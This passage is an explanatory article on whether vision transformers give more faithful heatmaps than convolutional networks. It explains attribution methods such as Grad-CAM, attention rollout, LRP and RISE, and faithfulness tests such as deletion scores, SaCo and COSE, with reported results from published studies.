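# Whether vision transformers produce more faithful heatmaps than convolutional networks

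## Heatmaps, faithfulness and the two kinds of network

An image classifier takes a picture and returns a score for every label on a fixed list, such as the 1,000 object classes of ImageNet, the photograph collection used in much of this research. A heatmap gives each pixel or patch a number for its importance to one of these scores. Software usually displays it as a coloured layer over the photograph, with red where the numbers are high. Some papers call it a "saliency map" or "attribution map". Developers use heatmaps to find out why a classifier fails. A doctor or factory inspector might use one to check that a prediction is based on the lesion or defect rather than something else in the picture. For any of these purposes, the heatmap has to be faithful, meaning that its numbers match how much each region actually influences the classifier's output.

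Two kinds of network do most of this classifying. Convolutional networks slide small learned filters over the whole image grid. Vision transformers, which arrived in 2020, cut the image into patches and pass information between them through an operation called attention. Attention is essentially a table of weights between patches. It is hard to test whether having this table makes a network easier to explain, as one might expect, because most of the tools for making and scoring heatmaps predate vision transformers, and "more faithful heatmaps" can mean several things.

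### From image to class score

ResNet-50 is a standard convolutional network in these comparisons. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) introduced it as one of a family of very deep networks. Its input is an image of 224 by 224 pixels. The first layer moves 7 by 7 filters across the image two pixels at a time, which produces a grid of 112 by 112 cells. Later stages shrink the grid to 56, 28, 14 and finally 7 cells a side. Each cell holds a list of numbers, one per filter, and the lists grow as the grid shrinks, from 64 numbers after the first layer to 2,048 at the end. The network then averages the 49 remaining cells into one list of 2,048 numbers, and a last layer turns that list into 1,000 class scores. The softmax function converts the scores into probabilities that sum to one.

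Most heatmaps from inside ResNet-50 use its final 7 by 7 grid, so each cell stands for a square of 32 by 32 pixels. This correspondence is only approximate, because every layer with filters wider than one cell mixes neighbouring cells. After fifty layers, the numbers in a cell depend on far more of the image than its own square.

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced ViT-B/16, the usual transformer example. The B stands for "Base", a version with 12 layers and 86 million parameters, and the 16 is the width of a patch in pixels. An image of height H and width W yields N = HW/P² patches of width P, so a 224 by 224 pixel image yields 196 patches in a 14 by 14 grid. To turn each patch into a token, the network flattens it into a vector, multiplies the vector by a learned matrix and adds a learned code for the patch's position. The network also adds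 a "class token", which belongs to no patch, to the front of the sequence.

In each layer, attention computes three vectors from every token: a query, a key and a value. These are stacked into matrices Q, K and V. The attention weights are A = softmax(QKᵀ/√d), where d is the length of a query, and the output is AV. Each token thus receives a weighted average of the values of all tokens, near or far. Each layer of ViT-B/16 does this in twelve parallel "heads", and a small feed-forward network then processes each token separately. Shortcut connections add each step's input to its output, as they do around the blocks of ResNet-50. After the last layer, only the class token goes to the classifier.

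The two networks differ in ways that matter for heatmaps. Convolution builds in a bias towards neighbouring positions at every layer, whereas ViT-B/16 must learn nearly all spatial relations from data, and its attention can pass information from a patch to any other token in a single step. ResNet-50 computes the class score directly from all 49 cells of its final feature map, while ViT-B/16 uses none of its 196 final patch tokens directly.

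Unlike ViT-B/16, Swin computes attention inside small windows, shrinks its grid in stages as a convolutional network does, and ends with 7 by 7 cells and no class token. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) compares seven transformers, of which only ViT-B/16 has a global class token.

### How to make a heatmap

The simplest heatmap is the input gradient, |∂F/∂x|: the rate at which the class score F changes when a pixel x changes slightly. Its flaw is that the rate can be zero at a pixel that matters. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x). The output climbs from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 2, but the function is flat beyond x = 1, so at x = 2 the gradient is zero and x gets no credit. Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, accumulates gradients along the straight line from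 a baseline image x′, usually black, to the real one:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

The pixel scores then sum to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness. Completeness guarantees the total but puts weaker limits on how it is divided among the pixels. With a black baseline, for instance, a black pixel always scores zero, however much its blackness contributed to the output.

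*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) computes a heatmap from a late layer instead of from pixels. Each filter k in the last convolutional layer produces a grid of values, Aₖ. The gradient of the class score with respect to Aₖ, averaged over all cells, gives a weight αₖ. The heatmap is ReLU(Σₖ αₖAₖ), where ReLU sets negative values to zero. On ResNet-50 the heatmap has 49 values, which software enlarges smoothly to the size of the image.

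Running Grad-CAM on ViT-B/16 requires rearranging the 196 patch tokens into their 14 by 14 grid and choosing a layer. The final layer's output doesn't work, because only the class token feeds the classifier and the gradient there is therefore zero for every patch. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, got their best results from the class token's entries in the last attention layer. Nishankar and colleagues use the normalisation step at the entrance to the last block. "Grad-CAM on a transformer" can therefore refer to somewhat different methods, and a poor result may reflect the adaptation as much as the network.

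RISE and LIME need no access to the inside of a network at all. In RISE, by Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, a program multiplies the image I by N random masks Mᵢ, records the class probability f for each masked image, and averages the masks with those probabilities as weights:

S = 1/(N·E[M]) × Σᵢ f(I ⊙ Mᵢ) · Mᵢ

The term E[M] corrects for how often a pixel is visible. Pixels that tend to be visible when the probability is high get high scores. To make each mask, the method enlarges and shifts a 7 by 7 grid of random zeros and ones. The method is slow because it runs the network on many masked copies of each image; Petsiuk and colleagues used 8,000 per image for ResNet-50. LIME also hides random parts of the image, but it hides superpixels, which are small regions of similar colour. It fits a linear model that predicts the network's output from which superpixels are visible, and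 uses the coefficients as importance scores.

Attention rollout uses only the attention weights, leaving out the value vectors and the feed-forward steps. Abnar and Zuidema (2020) devised it for language models in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*. They average each layer's attention heads into one matrix W, mix in the identity matrix I to represent the shortcut connections to get A = 0.5W + 0.5I, and multiply the A matrices of all the layers together. The class token's row of the product holds one score per patch. The calculation doesn't use the class score, so, as Chefer and colleagues point out, a photograph of a cat and a dog gets the same map for "cat" as for "dog".

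Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, starts from the class score and shares it out backwards. The shares in every layer sum to that score, which is the conservation principle that *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) takes as the method's definition. In a common version, unit j passes its value xⱼ through a weight wⱼᵢ to unit i above it, and receives the part of i's relevance that matches its part of i's positive input:

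Rⱼ = Σᵢ [xⱼ⁺wⱼᵢ⁺ / Σⱼ′ xⱼ′⁺wⱼ′ᵢ⁺] Rᵢ

The plus sign means that negative values count as zero. This suits a convolutional network with ReLU units but fits a transformer badly. Chefer and colleagues prove that, under the general form of the rule, the matrix products inside attention do not conserve total relevance. Shortcut connections do conserve it, but the individual shares can become extremely large. For example, if the two branches of a shortcut carry e¹⁰ and 1 − e¹⁰, which sum to 1, the rule gives them relevances of about 22,026 and −22,025. Chefer and colleagues rescale the two branches to prevent this, weight the relevance of each attention matrix by its gradient, keep the positive part, and combine the layers as rollout does. A later variant, AttnLRP, adds a rule for the softmax inside attention. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) describes DynamicLRP, which applies its rules to individual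 operations in a network's computation graph, so the type of layer matters less.

Rollout and AttnLRP have no counterpart on ResNet-50 because it has no attention matrices. They do not suit every transformer either. Of the seven transformers Nishankar and colleagues studied, they could apply the two methods properly only to ViT-B/16, and they left the cells for the other six empty. Gradients, Integrated Gradients, RISE and LIME run unchanged on both kinds of network, and Grad-CAM runs on both after the rearrangement. LRP exists for both, but with different rules.

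### Faithful to what

Selvaraju and colleagues define faithfulness as a heatmap's ability to accurately explain the function that the model learned. For example, a classifier might have learned to label images "cow" when they contain grass. In a photograph of a cow in a meadow, its "cow" score would then barely change when the cow is covered but drop sharply when the grass is covered. A faithful heatmap for this classifier would highlight the grass and not the cow.

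The same heatmap fails on localisation, the degree to which a map falls on the labelled object. Researchers often measure localisation because people have already drawn boxes around the objects in large image collections, whereas nobody has a record of which pixels a network used. The grass map also clashes with human intuition. A viewer might well prefer a map that is red on the cow, but that map would hide the fault. Stability is a separate property, and means that a map hardly changes when the image changes imperceptibly. A map can be perfectly stable without being faithful, for example if it marks the centre of every picture whatever the network does.

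Selvaraju and colleagues trained a convolutional network on image-search results to tell doctors from nurses, and its Grad-CAM maps highlighted faces and hairstyles. In the training pictures, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After they added pictures of female doctors and male nurses, test accuracy rose from 82% to 90%. The original maps would have scored badly on a localisation test with boxes around stethoscopes.

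Measuring faithfulness requires changing the image. Selvaraju and colleagues covered patches, recorded how much the class score changed, and compared the resulting ranking of patches with the heatmap's. Grad-CAM reached a rank correlation of 0.254 over 2,510 images, where 1 is full agreement. This correlation is weak, though higher than those of the older methods in their comparison.

### Deletion and insertion scores

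The most common tests come from Petsiuk and colleagues. To compute the deletion score of a heatmap:

1. Run the network on the intact image and record the probability of the predicted class.
2. Set the pixels with the highest heatmap scores to zero, a fixed number at a time, and record the probability again after each step.
3. Carry on down the ranking until the whole image is blank.
4. Plot the probability against the fraction of pixels removed and take the area under the curve.

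A smaller area counts as better, because removing the parts of the image that matter should make the probability drop early. A probability that starts at 0.9 and falls in a straight line to zero scores 0.09 if it reaches zero when a fifth of the image is gone, and 0.45 if it reaches zero only when the whole image is gone.

For the insertion score, the program instead starts from a heavily blurred copy, restores the original pixels in order of importance, and takes the area under the rising curve, where higher counts as better. Petsiuk and colleagues chose blur as the starting point because an oval region pasted on a plain canvas can be mistaken for a balloon. They used a constant value for deletion, since a good classifier can often fill in a small blurred region from its surroundings.

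*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) finds that sharp maps score better on deletion and spread-out maps score better on insertion. It notes that deletion tests images close to the original, while insertion starts far from it.

These scores were a way to rank heatmap methods on one fixed network. Comparing transformers with convolutional networks means fixing the images and changing the network, and then the scores also depend on things unrelated to the heatmap. In the example above, the network started at a confidence of 0.9 and had a deletion score of 0.09. A second network that started at 0.6 and lost confidence at the same proportional pace would score 0.06, which is a third lower and so counts as better, even though its heatmap ranks the pixels no better. On insertion, its lower confidence would count against it.

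The original results of Petsiuk and colleagues already contain a case of this, between two convolutional networks:

| Method | Deletion, ResNet-50 | Deletion, VGG-16 | Insertion, ResNet-50 | Insertion, VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.108 | 0.098 | 0.727 | 0.666 |
| LIME | 0.122 | 0.101 | 0.694 | 0.617 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.123 | 0.109 | 0.677 | 0.615 |
| Sliding window | 0.142 | 0.116 | 0.662 | 0.592 |

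The four methods rank in the same order in every column. For every method, though, VGG-16 scores better on deletion and ResNet-50 scores better on insertion. Petsiuk and colleagues describe the values as better for ResNet-50, which is true only of insertion. This pattern would arise if ResNet-50 simply gave higher probabilities than VGG-16 throughout.

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024), in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, conclude that step-by-step deletion cannot be used to compare models, because a change in a model's confidence alone can change the score. They also repeat an objection that Sundararajan and colleagues raised in 2017. An image with holes in it may be unlike anything the network was trained on, so the output may drop because of the holes themselves and not because of what was removed. This error is known as missingness bias, and its size varies between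 networks.

### Three claims in one sentence

"Transformers give more faithful heatmaps" can mean that a given method, such as RISE or Grad-CAM, produces more faithful heatmaps for a transformer than for a convolutional network. This is the cleanest comparison, but it is fair only if the method suits both kinds of network, and Grad-CAM was designed for convolutional ones.

The claim can also mean that the best method available for transformers beats the best one available for convolutional networks. Someone choosing a network for a hospital would want to know this. A new method can change the answer, and scores vary widely between methods on the same network. Chefer and colleagues scored several methods on the same ViT-Base, using a variant of the deletion score that tracks accuracy, in percent, instead of probability. Lower is better on this measure. The original LRP got 41.9, Grad-CAM 34.1,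 rollout 20.1 and their own method 17.0.

The strongest version of the claim is that transformers need no separate explanation method because their attention weights are already the explanation. That could be false even if some other method made transformers easier to explain than convolutional networks.

In a small study, *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, Jia, Zhao and Li (2026) trained four networks on maps of defective chips on silicon wafers. A small vision transformer with attention rollout got a deletion score of 0.211 (lower is better), while two convolutional networks and a small Swin, all with Grad-CAM, got between 0.432 and 0.525. Because Swin is also a transformer, these scores don't show a clear advantage for attention. Resolution may explain part of the gap, because the images were only 64 pixels wide, which gave rollout 256 patches to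 rank but Grad-CAM on Swin only a 2-by-2 grid.

Jia and colleagues then ran RISE on all four networks, and every one scored about 0.1, so most of the transformer's lead disappeared when the method was the same. RISE also beat the method native to each network, which means the best available maps for each network score nearly the same. On the vision transformer itself, rollout was about twice as far from zero as RISE, which gives little support to the view that attention weights make other methods unnecessary. The original ranking of the network families also reversed when Jia and colleagues replaced removed pixels with blur instead of zeros.

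## The claim that attention makes transformers interpretable by nature

The view that attention weights already explain a prediction is based on a real difference between transformers and convolutional networks. In ViT-B/16, attention is the only operation that moves information between tokens, since the feed-forward networks and shortcut connections handle each token separately. The classifier receives only the class token, so whatever a patch contributes to the prediction must reach that token through attention weights, directly or by way of other patches. If all the weights along these routes were zero, removing the patch's token would not change any class score.

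The network also computes these weights anew for each image as part of making the prediction, so mapping them requires no random masks, baseline image or gradients. ResNet-50's filters are the same for every image, and its last step gives all 49 cells equal weight, so finding out which cells mattered takes a separate calculation.

In *Is it Time to Replace CNNs with Transformers for Medical Images?*, Matsoukas, Haslum and colleagues (2021) make this case for medicine. They trained ResNet-50 and DeiT-S, a vision transformer of about the same size, to grade eye disease from retinal photographs, classify skin lesions and find masses in mammograms. The two networks performed similarly when both started from ImageNet weights, which left interpretability as a reason to switch to transformers. They argue that attention gives insight into decisions "for free", while Grad-CAM gives only a coarse picture.

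Their evidence is one figure with Grad-CAM maps from ResNet-50 next to attention maps from DeiT-S. The attention falls on features such as the rim of a skin lesion or bleeding in the retina. They admit that the difference in quality had yet to be quantified. Some of the difference comes from resolution, because each of DeiT-S's 16-pixel patches has a quarter of the area of a 32-pixel cell in ResNet-50. The figure also shows only the top half of the attention, which removes weaker values that might clutter the map.

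### Object outlines without labels

Matsoukas and colleagues cite *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (Caron, Touvron and colleagues, 2021) on the quality of attention maps. That paper introduced DINO, a way to train a network without labels. DINO cuts large and small crops from each picture. A "student" network processes all the crops and a "teacher" network only the large ones, and training pushes the student's output for one crop towards the teacher's output for another. The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's.

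In the last layer of a vision transformer trained this way, the class token's attention traces the outlines of objects. Caron and colleagues measured this on PASCAL VOC 2012, a set of photographs with ground-truth object masks, using ViT-S/16, a smaller model than ViT-B/16. They kept the patches that together received 60% of the attention and compared them with the true mask using Jaccard similarity, which is the area two masks share divided by the area they cover together, expressed as a percentage.

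| Training of ViT-S/16 | Jaccard similarity |
|---|---|
| None (random weights) | 22.0 |
| With labels | 27.3 |
| DINO | 45.9 |
| MoCo-v2 (no labels) | 46.3 |
| SwAV (no labels) | 46.8 |
| BYOL (no labels) | 47.8 |

The network trained with labels gained only 5.3 points over an untrained one, and 1.9 points with 8-pixel patches. All six networks have the same attention mechanism and differ only in training, so attention alone cannot produce the outlines. The outlines are also faintest in the supervised network, the kind most heatmap studies try to explain.

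Caron and colleagues give little evidence for their comparison with convolutional networks. They state in their abstract that information about object outlines emerges less clearly in convolutional networks, but their table of overlaps has no convolutional row. They also say that self-supervised convolutional networks contain this information, although extracting it takes dedicated methods.

Another of their tests, which does include both kinds of network, tracks objects through video by matching features between frames. The DINO transformer scored 61.8 with 16-pixel patches and 69.9 with 8-pixel patches, where higher is better. A convolutional ResNet-18 that other researchers had trained on video scored 67.6. The test uses patch tokens rather than attention weights, and the networks had different training data, so it is weak evidence either way. Even so, *COSE* (2023), a comparison of heatmaps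 from both kinds of network, cites the segmentation results of unsupervised transformers and speculates that the advantage extends to explanations.

Inferring faithfulness from an attention map's overlap with an object is a big step, because overlap measures only localisation. DINO also trains the class token without labels, so there is no class score for the map to explain.

Later work weakens the case that the outlines are a general property of attention. *Teaching Matters* (2022) measured overlap at every layer and found that supervised transformers did much worse than self-supervised ones in the later layers, though the two were closer in the early and middle layers. The last layer, which people usually display, is therefore a poor choice for a supervised network. *ViTAMINS* (2026) again finds, by eye, that attention separates objects from background under several self-supervised methods.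 *Finding Distributed Object-Centric Properties in Self-Supervised Transformers* (2026) gets cleaner object maps by keeping only the heads that carry object information. The choice of heads evidently matters, and Caron and colleagues took their example masks from the best head of each network.

A clear example of the effect of training comes from Chung, Won and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Visual Explanations of Attention Maps for Transformer-based Medical Imaging*. They trained ViT-B/16 to detect polyps in images of the bowel, starting from four different sets of weights, and checked on 50 images whether the point of highest attention fell inside a box that medical experts had drawn around the polyp:

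| Starting weights | Classification accuracy | Attention peak inside the box |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 96.0% | 96% |
| ImageNet with labels | 99.7% | 36% |
| ImageNet with DINO | 99.6% | 68% |
| ImageNet with MAE (no labels) | 99.6% | 96% |

The most accurate network had by far the worst attention map. A localisation test cannot show whether the network used image regions outside the box or its attention weights do not reflect what it used.

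### Why a weight is not an influence

The arithmetic of a single layer explains how attention weights can mislead. Attention changes the class token by

Δz = Σₕ Σⱼ aₕⱼ Oₕ vₕⱼ

where aₕⱼ is the weight that head h gives to token j, vₕⱼ is that token's value vector, and Oₕ is a learned matrix that converts the head's output back into the form of a token. An attention map displays only the weights a.

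Suppose that the "dog" score rises when the class token moves in a certain direction. Three patches have attention weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and their converted values have components of 0, −1 and 3 in that direction. The first patch then adds nothing to the score, the second lowers it by 0.3, and the third raises it by 0.3. The attention map ranks the irrelevant first patch highest and the third, the only one that supports "dog", lowest. It also shows the second patch as support, because attention weights are never negative.

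The shortcut connection then adds Δz to what the class token already contains, which may be much larger. A feed-forward network transforms the sum non-linearly, and later layers can amplify or cancel the result.

By the last layer of ViT-B/16, the eleven earlier layers have mixed information among the patch tokens, so a large attention weight on the top-left token doesn't mean that the top-left pixels mattered. The network also computes the attention weights before any class score, so raw attention gives the same map for all 1,000 classes.

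### What rollout repairs

Attention rollout accounts for the way layers mix information between tokens. Abnar and Zuidema derive it by treating a layer's output as V + WV = (W + I)V, where V holds the token vectors and W the averaged attention weights. Rollout halves each layer's W + I so that its rows sum to one, then multiplies the resulting matrices across layers. A patch's score is the sum over all routes from that patch to the class token, where each route contributes the product of the weights along it.

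Take a network with two layers and two patches. In the last layer, the class token gives patch 1 a weight of 0.2 and patch 2 a weight of 0.8, so raw attention puts patch 2 far ahead. But suppose that in the first layer patch 2 took 0.9 of its attention from patch 1 and only 0.1 from itself, that patch 1 attended only to itself, and that the class token divided its attention equally between the two patches. After the halving, the last layer's row for the class token is 0.5 for itself, 0.1 for patch 1 and 0.4 for patch 2. The rollout scores are:

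- Patch 1: 0.5 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.45 = 0.405
- Patch 2: 0.5 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 0 + 0.4 × 0.55 = 0.345

The remaining 0.25 belongs to the class token. Patch 1 now has the largest share, because much of what the class token received from patch 2 had come from patch 1.

Rollout still ignores value vectors, feed-forward networks and the class. By convention, it weights the shortcut and attention equally, whatever their real sizes in a given layer. It also averages the heads, so a noisy head counts as much as an informative one. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) uses "information flow" only for what the rollout calculation encodes, not for what happens to the network's hidden states.

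Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on text. They trained a six-layer transformer to predict whether a missing verb is singular or plural, blanked out one word at a time, and compared the effect on the output with the attention scores. For the last layer, the rank correlation was 0.29 with raw attention and 0.71 with rollout. Rollout did much less well on a larger pretrained model that classifies the sentiment of sentences. There they compared the scores with gradients instead, and the correlations were 0.09 for raw attention and 0.13 for rollout.

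### The dispute over attention as explanation

Researchers studying text models had argued over the same question before vision transformers existed. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, asked whether attention weights agree with other measures of importance, namely gradients and the effect of leaving out one word. They also asked whether different weights would have changed the prediction, which they tested by shuffling the weights and then by searching for weights as different as possible from the originals that left the output nearly unchanged. According to *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023), the answer to both questions was largely no. It is hard to call one attention map the reason for an output if a very different map produces the same output.

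Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, object that this search detaches the attention weights from the parameters that compute them. Jain and Wallace also searched separately for every input, so their alternative weights may not be ones that any single trained model would produce. This is a good objection to the search, but a weaker one to the finding that attention weights correlate only weakly with the effect of leaving words out, which is closer to faithfulness as image researchers measure it. The original experiments used recurrent text models, so they give a reason to test attention in vision transformers but don't show whether it is faithful there.

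### High-norm background tokens

A further problem with large vision transformers is that their attention maps can contain isolated spots of very high attention, often in empty background. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) found these spots in DINOv2 (the successor of DINO), in the supervised DeiT-III and in OpenCLIP, which learns from captions, but not in the original DINO, the source of the famous outlines. The spots belong to tokens whose vectors are about ten times as long as normal. In the largest DINOv2 model, these tokens were 2.37% of the total. They emerged around layer 15 of 40, after a third of the training, and only in the three largest of six model sizes.

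These high-norm tokens sit on patches that look much like their neighbours, such as patches of plain background. Darcet and colleagues trained linear models on single tokens to find out what the tokens contain. The models predicted a normal token's position in the image with 41.7% accuracy, but a high-norm token's position with only 22.8%. They identified the type of aircraft in a photograph with 79.1% accuracy from one high-norm token and 17.1% from a normal one. Darcet and colleagues conclude that the network reuses redundant patch tokens to store information about the whole image.

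A bright spot on an empty patch of sky may therefore mark a token that does influence the prediction. But drawing the token's weight over the sky is a mistake, because the information the token now holds came from elsewhere in the image.

Their remedy is to train the network with a few extra tokens, called registers, that belong to no patch. The high-norm patch tokens disappeared, and the accuracy of DeiT-III stayed at 84.7%. LOST, a program that finds objects from a network's features without labels, improved from 35.3 to 55.4 on DINOv2 and from 11.7 to 27.1 on DeiT-III, but fell from 38.8 to 37.1 on OpenCLIP. These are again localisation results. The registers presumably store the global information that the high-norm patch tokens used to hold. Because registers belong to no patch, a heatmap cannot show the attention that goes to them, so a cleaner map could leave out part of what the class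 token received.

*Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) avoids the retraining by editing the activations of the neurons that create the high-norm tokens. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) also studies Swin and PVT, which have no class token, so it has to build their attention maps by averaging the attention that each token receives from all the others. These maps no longer show what goes into the classifier, which was the main appeal of attention maps.

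### The SaCo test

Wu, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *On the Faithfulness of Vision Transformer Explanations*, tested attention maps by changing images and recording the effect on the prediction. Their score, SaCo, differs from the deletion score in that it removes each group of pixels on its own, instead of on top of everything removed before. It also takes account of how large the heatmap's scores are, and not just their order:

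1. Rank the pixels by heatmap score and divide them into K groups of equal size, for example ten.
2. Add up the heatmap scores within each group. The total is the group's salience.
3. Replace one group with the image's mean value, leave the rest intact, and record how far the probability of the predicted class falls. Repeat for every group.
4. Compare every pair of groups. If the group with more salience caused at least as large a fall, add the difference in salience to the total. If not, subtract it.
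5. Divide the total by the sum of all the differences.

Three groups with saliences of 6, 3 and 1 might cause falls of 0.30, 0.05 and 0.10. The first group has the highest salience and causes the largest fall, so its differences in salience from the other two, 3 and 5, are added. The second group has a higher salience than the third but causes a smaller fall, so their difference, 2, is subtracted. The score is (3 + 5 − 2)/(3 + 5 + 2) = 0.6. A perfect ordering scores 1, and a random map scores zero on average.

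Wu and colleagues scored ten methods on ImageNet and averaged the results over ViT-B, ViT-L and DeiT-B. Seven of them, with three choices of K:

| Method | K = 5 | K = 10 | K = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention, last layer | 0.320 | 0.184 | 0.141 |
| Rollout | 0.337 | 0.245 | 0.196 |
| Transformer-MM (attention weighted by gradients, all layers) | 0.604 | 0.456 | 0.365 |
| ATTCAT (attention-based class activation) | 0.318 | 0.363 | 0.362 |
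| Method of Chefer and colleagues | 0.568 | 0.390 | 0.291 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.159 | 0.165 | 0.179 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.166 | 0.114 | 0.100 |

Methods that used attention generally did better than those that didn't, and gradients made the largest difference. With ten groups, weighting the last layer's attention by its gradient raised the score from 0.184 to 0.378. Also combining all layers raised it to 0.456.

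This supports using attention as one part of an explanation method, but it counts against the claim that attention needs no outside method. The gradient comes from a backward pass that starts at a chosen class score, as in Grad-CAM. Attention alone did only slightly better than Integrated Gradients with ten groups, and worse with twenty.

The ranking of methods also depends on the test. Integrated Gradients came first on three common scores that measure the effect of progressively removing pixels, starting with the most important, but last on a score that starts with the least important. Wu and colleagues distrust these cumulative scores because random maps did about as well on them as some advanced methods. In one example, removing the top 30% of pixels lowered the network's confidence by more than 0.9 whether the pixel ranking came from Chefer and colleagues' method, raw attention or random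 numbers.

SaCo also has weaknesses. It still replaces removed pixels with a flat value, so missingness bias remains, though probably less of it when nine-tenths of the image stays in place. If two regions each contain enough evidence for the prediction, removing either one alone changes little, so a heatmap that marks both gets a lower score. Squaring all the values in a heatmap can also change its SaCo score, even though the ranking of pixels stays the same.

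Wu and colleagues tested three transformers and no convolutional network, so their results can rank heatmap methods for transformers but cannot show that transformers have more faithful heatmaps than ResNet-50. The low score for Grad-CAM is for a version adapted to transformers.

### Attention maps since 2025

Newer methods mostly try to repair rollout. *GMAR* (2025) uses gradients to combine the heads. Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari (2025), in *There is More to Attention*, run rollout separately for each head, keep only values well above that head's average, and merge the heads. A second version first multiplies the attention by the gradient of the class score. On photographs of Mexican buildings, the deletion score (lower is better) was 0.345 for ordinary rollout, 0.323 with the filter and 0.282 with both filter and gradient. AttnLRP scored 0.315 and Grad-CAM 0.414. The standard deviations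 across images were about 0.15 to 0.19, so the smaller gaps mean little. The gradient again helped more than the filter, and the comparison again included no convolutional network.

On transformers, Grad-CAM does better than some attention-based methods and worse than others. Chung and colleagues found it clearly worse than raw attention at locating disease, but *Evaluating the Explainability of Vision Transformers in Medical Imaging* (2025) ranks it above a gradient-weighted rollout.

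Jia and colleagues did include convolutional networks, and they turned the claim about attention into a prediction. Their "native-readout hypothesis" predicts that methods like rollout, which read the operations a network uses to route information, should produce more faithful maps than methods that reconstruct importance from outside. Results on wafer maps matched this prediction when black replaced the removed pixels. When blur replaced them instead, the score for rollout on the transformer rose from 0.221 to 0.693, while the score for Grad-CAM on a small ResNet rose only from 0.486 to 0.559.

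They then repeated the test on MVTec AD, a collection of photographs of industrial products with every defect outlined, using 200 pictures of defective items and one training run per network:

| Network and method | Deletion (lower is better) | Overlap with the defect (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 with added attention modules, Grad-CAM | 0.413 | 0.133 |
| Swin, Grad-CAM | 0.509 | 0.102 |
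| DenseNet-121 (convolutional), Grad-CAM | 0.671 | 0.141 |
| Small vision transformer, rollout | 0.770 | 0.244 |

Rollout matched the defects best but had the worst deletion score. The deletion scores need some caution because they compare networks that differ in confidence, and because a blacked-out patch may itself look like a defect and keep the "defective" probability high. RISE allows a comparison on the transformer alone, but its results were unstable here. It beat rollout with a score of 0.656 when its masks were coarse, but fell behind with 0.989 and 0.914 when Jia and colleagues made the masks finer and used 50 pictures. Someone who judged the four networks by how well their maps fit the visible defects would still have picked the transformer, but the deletion test does not support that choice.

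## A 2023 study that found better explanations for transformers

Rollout has no convolutional counterpart, but methods based on gradients or masks run on both kinds of network and allow a direct comparison. In *COSE*, Rangel Daroya, Aaron Sun and Subhransu Maji applied seven such methods to two convolutional networks and two transformers, and concluded that most of the methods explain transformers better. This is the most direct finding in favour of transformers, but later researchers seem to have made little use of it. For instance, Nishankar and colleagues list six earlier evaluations of heatmaps and do not include *COSE*.

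Daroya, Sun and Maji test heatmaps using changes that a network meets in ordinary use. They flip or brighten the image, as they also did during training, rather than removing parts of it. They argue that unnatural images take a network outside its training data, where it is hard to justify any expectation about how the heatmap should behave. They have a similar doubt about *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), which replaces a trained network's weights with random ones and checks that the heatmap changes. That test has a good motive, because the output of an edge detector, which uses no network, can look much like a heatmap. Daroya and colleagues keep the idea of altering the weights, but take the altered weights from earlier stages of normal training.

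### How the score works

COSE combines two properties, consistency and sensitivity. Consistency means that when a change to the image doesn't alter the predicted class, the heatmap moves only as the image does. It should flip if the image is flipped and stay the same if the image is brightened. Sensitivity means that the heatmap changes when the predicted class changes, whether because the image was altered or because the model has different weights.

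Both need a measure of how alike two maps A and B are. Daroya and colleagues use the structural similarity index, or SSIM, after undoing any flip, shift or rotation:

SSIM(A, B) = [(2μ_A μ_B + C₁)(2σ_AB + C₂)] / [(μ_A² + μ_B² + C₁)(σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)]

Here μ is a map's average value, σ² its variance and σ_AB the covariance of the two maps. The small constants C₁ and C₂ prevent division by values near zero. Identical maps score 1. Consistency is the average SSIM over all pairs of maps for which the class stayed the same, and sensitivity is the average of 1 − SSIM over all pairs for which it changed. The final score is their harmonic mean, which lies closer to the lower of the two:

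COSE = 2 × consistency × sensitivity / (consistency + sensitivity) × 100%

Suppose a network's prediction for a photograph of a bird stays the same after a flip and after a colour change, and the new heatmaps have similarities of 0.80 and 0.70 to the original. Consistency is the average, 0.75. The prediction changes after a large rotation and when an early version of the network is used, and these heatmaps have similarities of 0.50 and 0.30 to the original. Sensitivity is the average of the differences, 0.50 and 0.70, which is 0.60. COSE is then 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / 1.35, or about 67%. A heatmap that never changed would have a consistency of 1 but a sensitivity of 0, and so a COSE of 0.

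A useless method can still score fairly high. If its maps have an average similarity of q whether or not the class changes, consistency is q, sensitivity is 1 − q, and COSE is 2q(1 − q). This reaches 50% when q is 0.5, which a fixed blob with the right amount of random noise could achieve. Most of the scores in the study lie between 50% and 70%, so they are closer to the score of a useless method than they appear.

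### The networks and their scores

The transformers were ViT-B/16 and Swin-T, a small Swin. The convolutional networks were ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt, a 2022 design that borrows many features from Swin. Daroya and colleagues started some versions of each network from weights trained on ImageNet with labels and others from self-supervised weights, for 11 versions in all: four of ViT-B/16, two of Swin-T, three of ResNet-50 and two of ConvNeXt. They trained every version further, separately on five image collections: CIFAR-10 (small pictures of everyday objects), Caltech 101 (objects), CUB200 (bird species), EuroSAT (satellite images) and Oxford102 (flowers).

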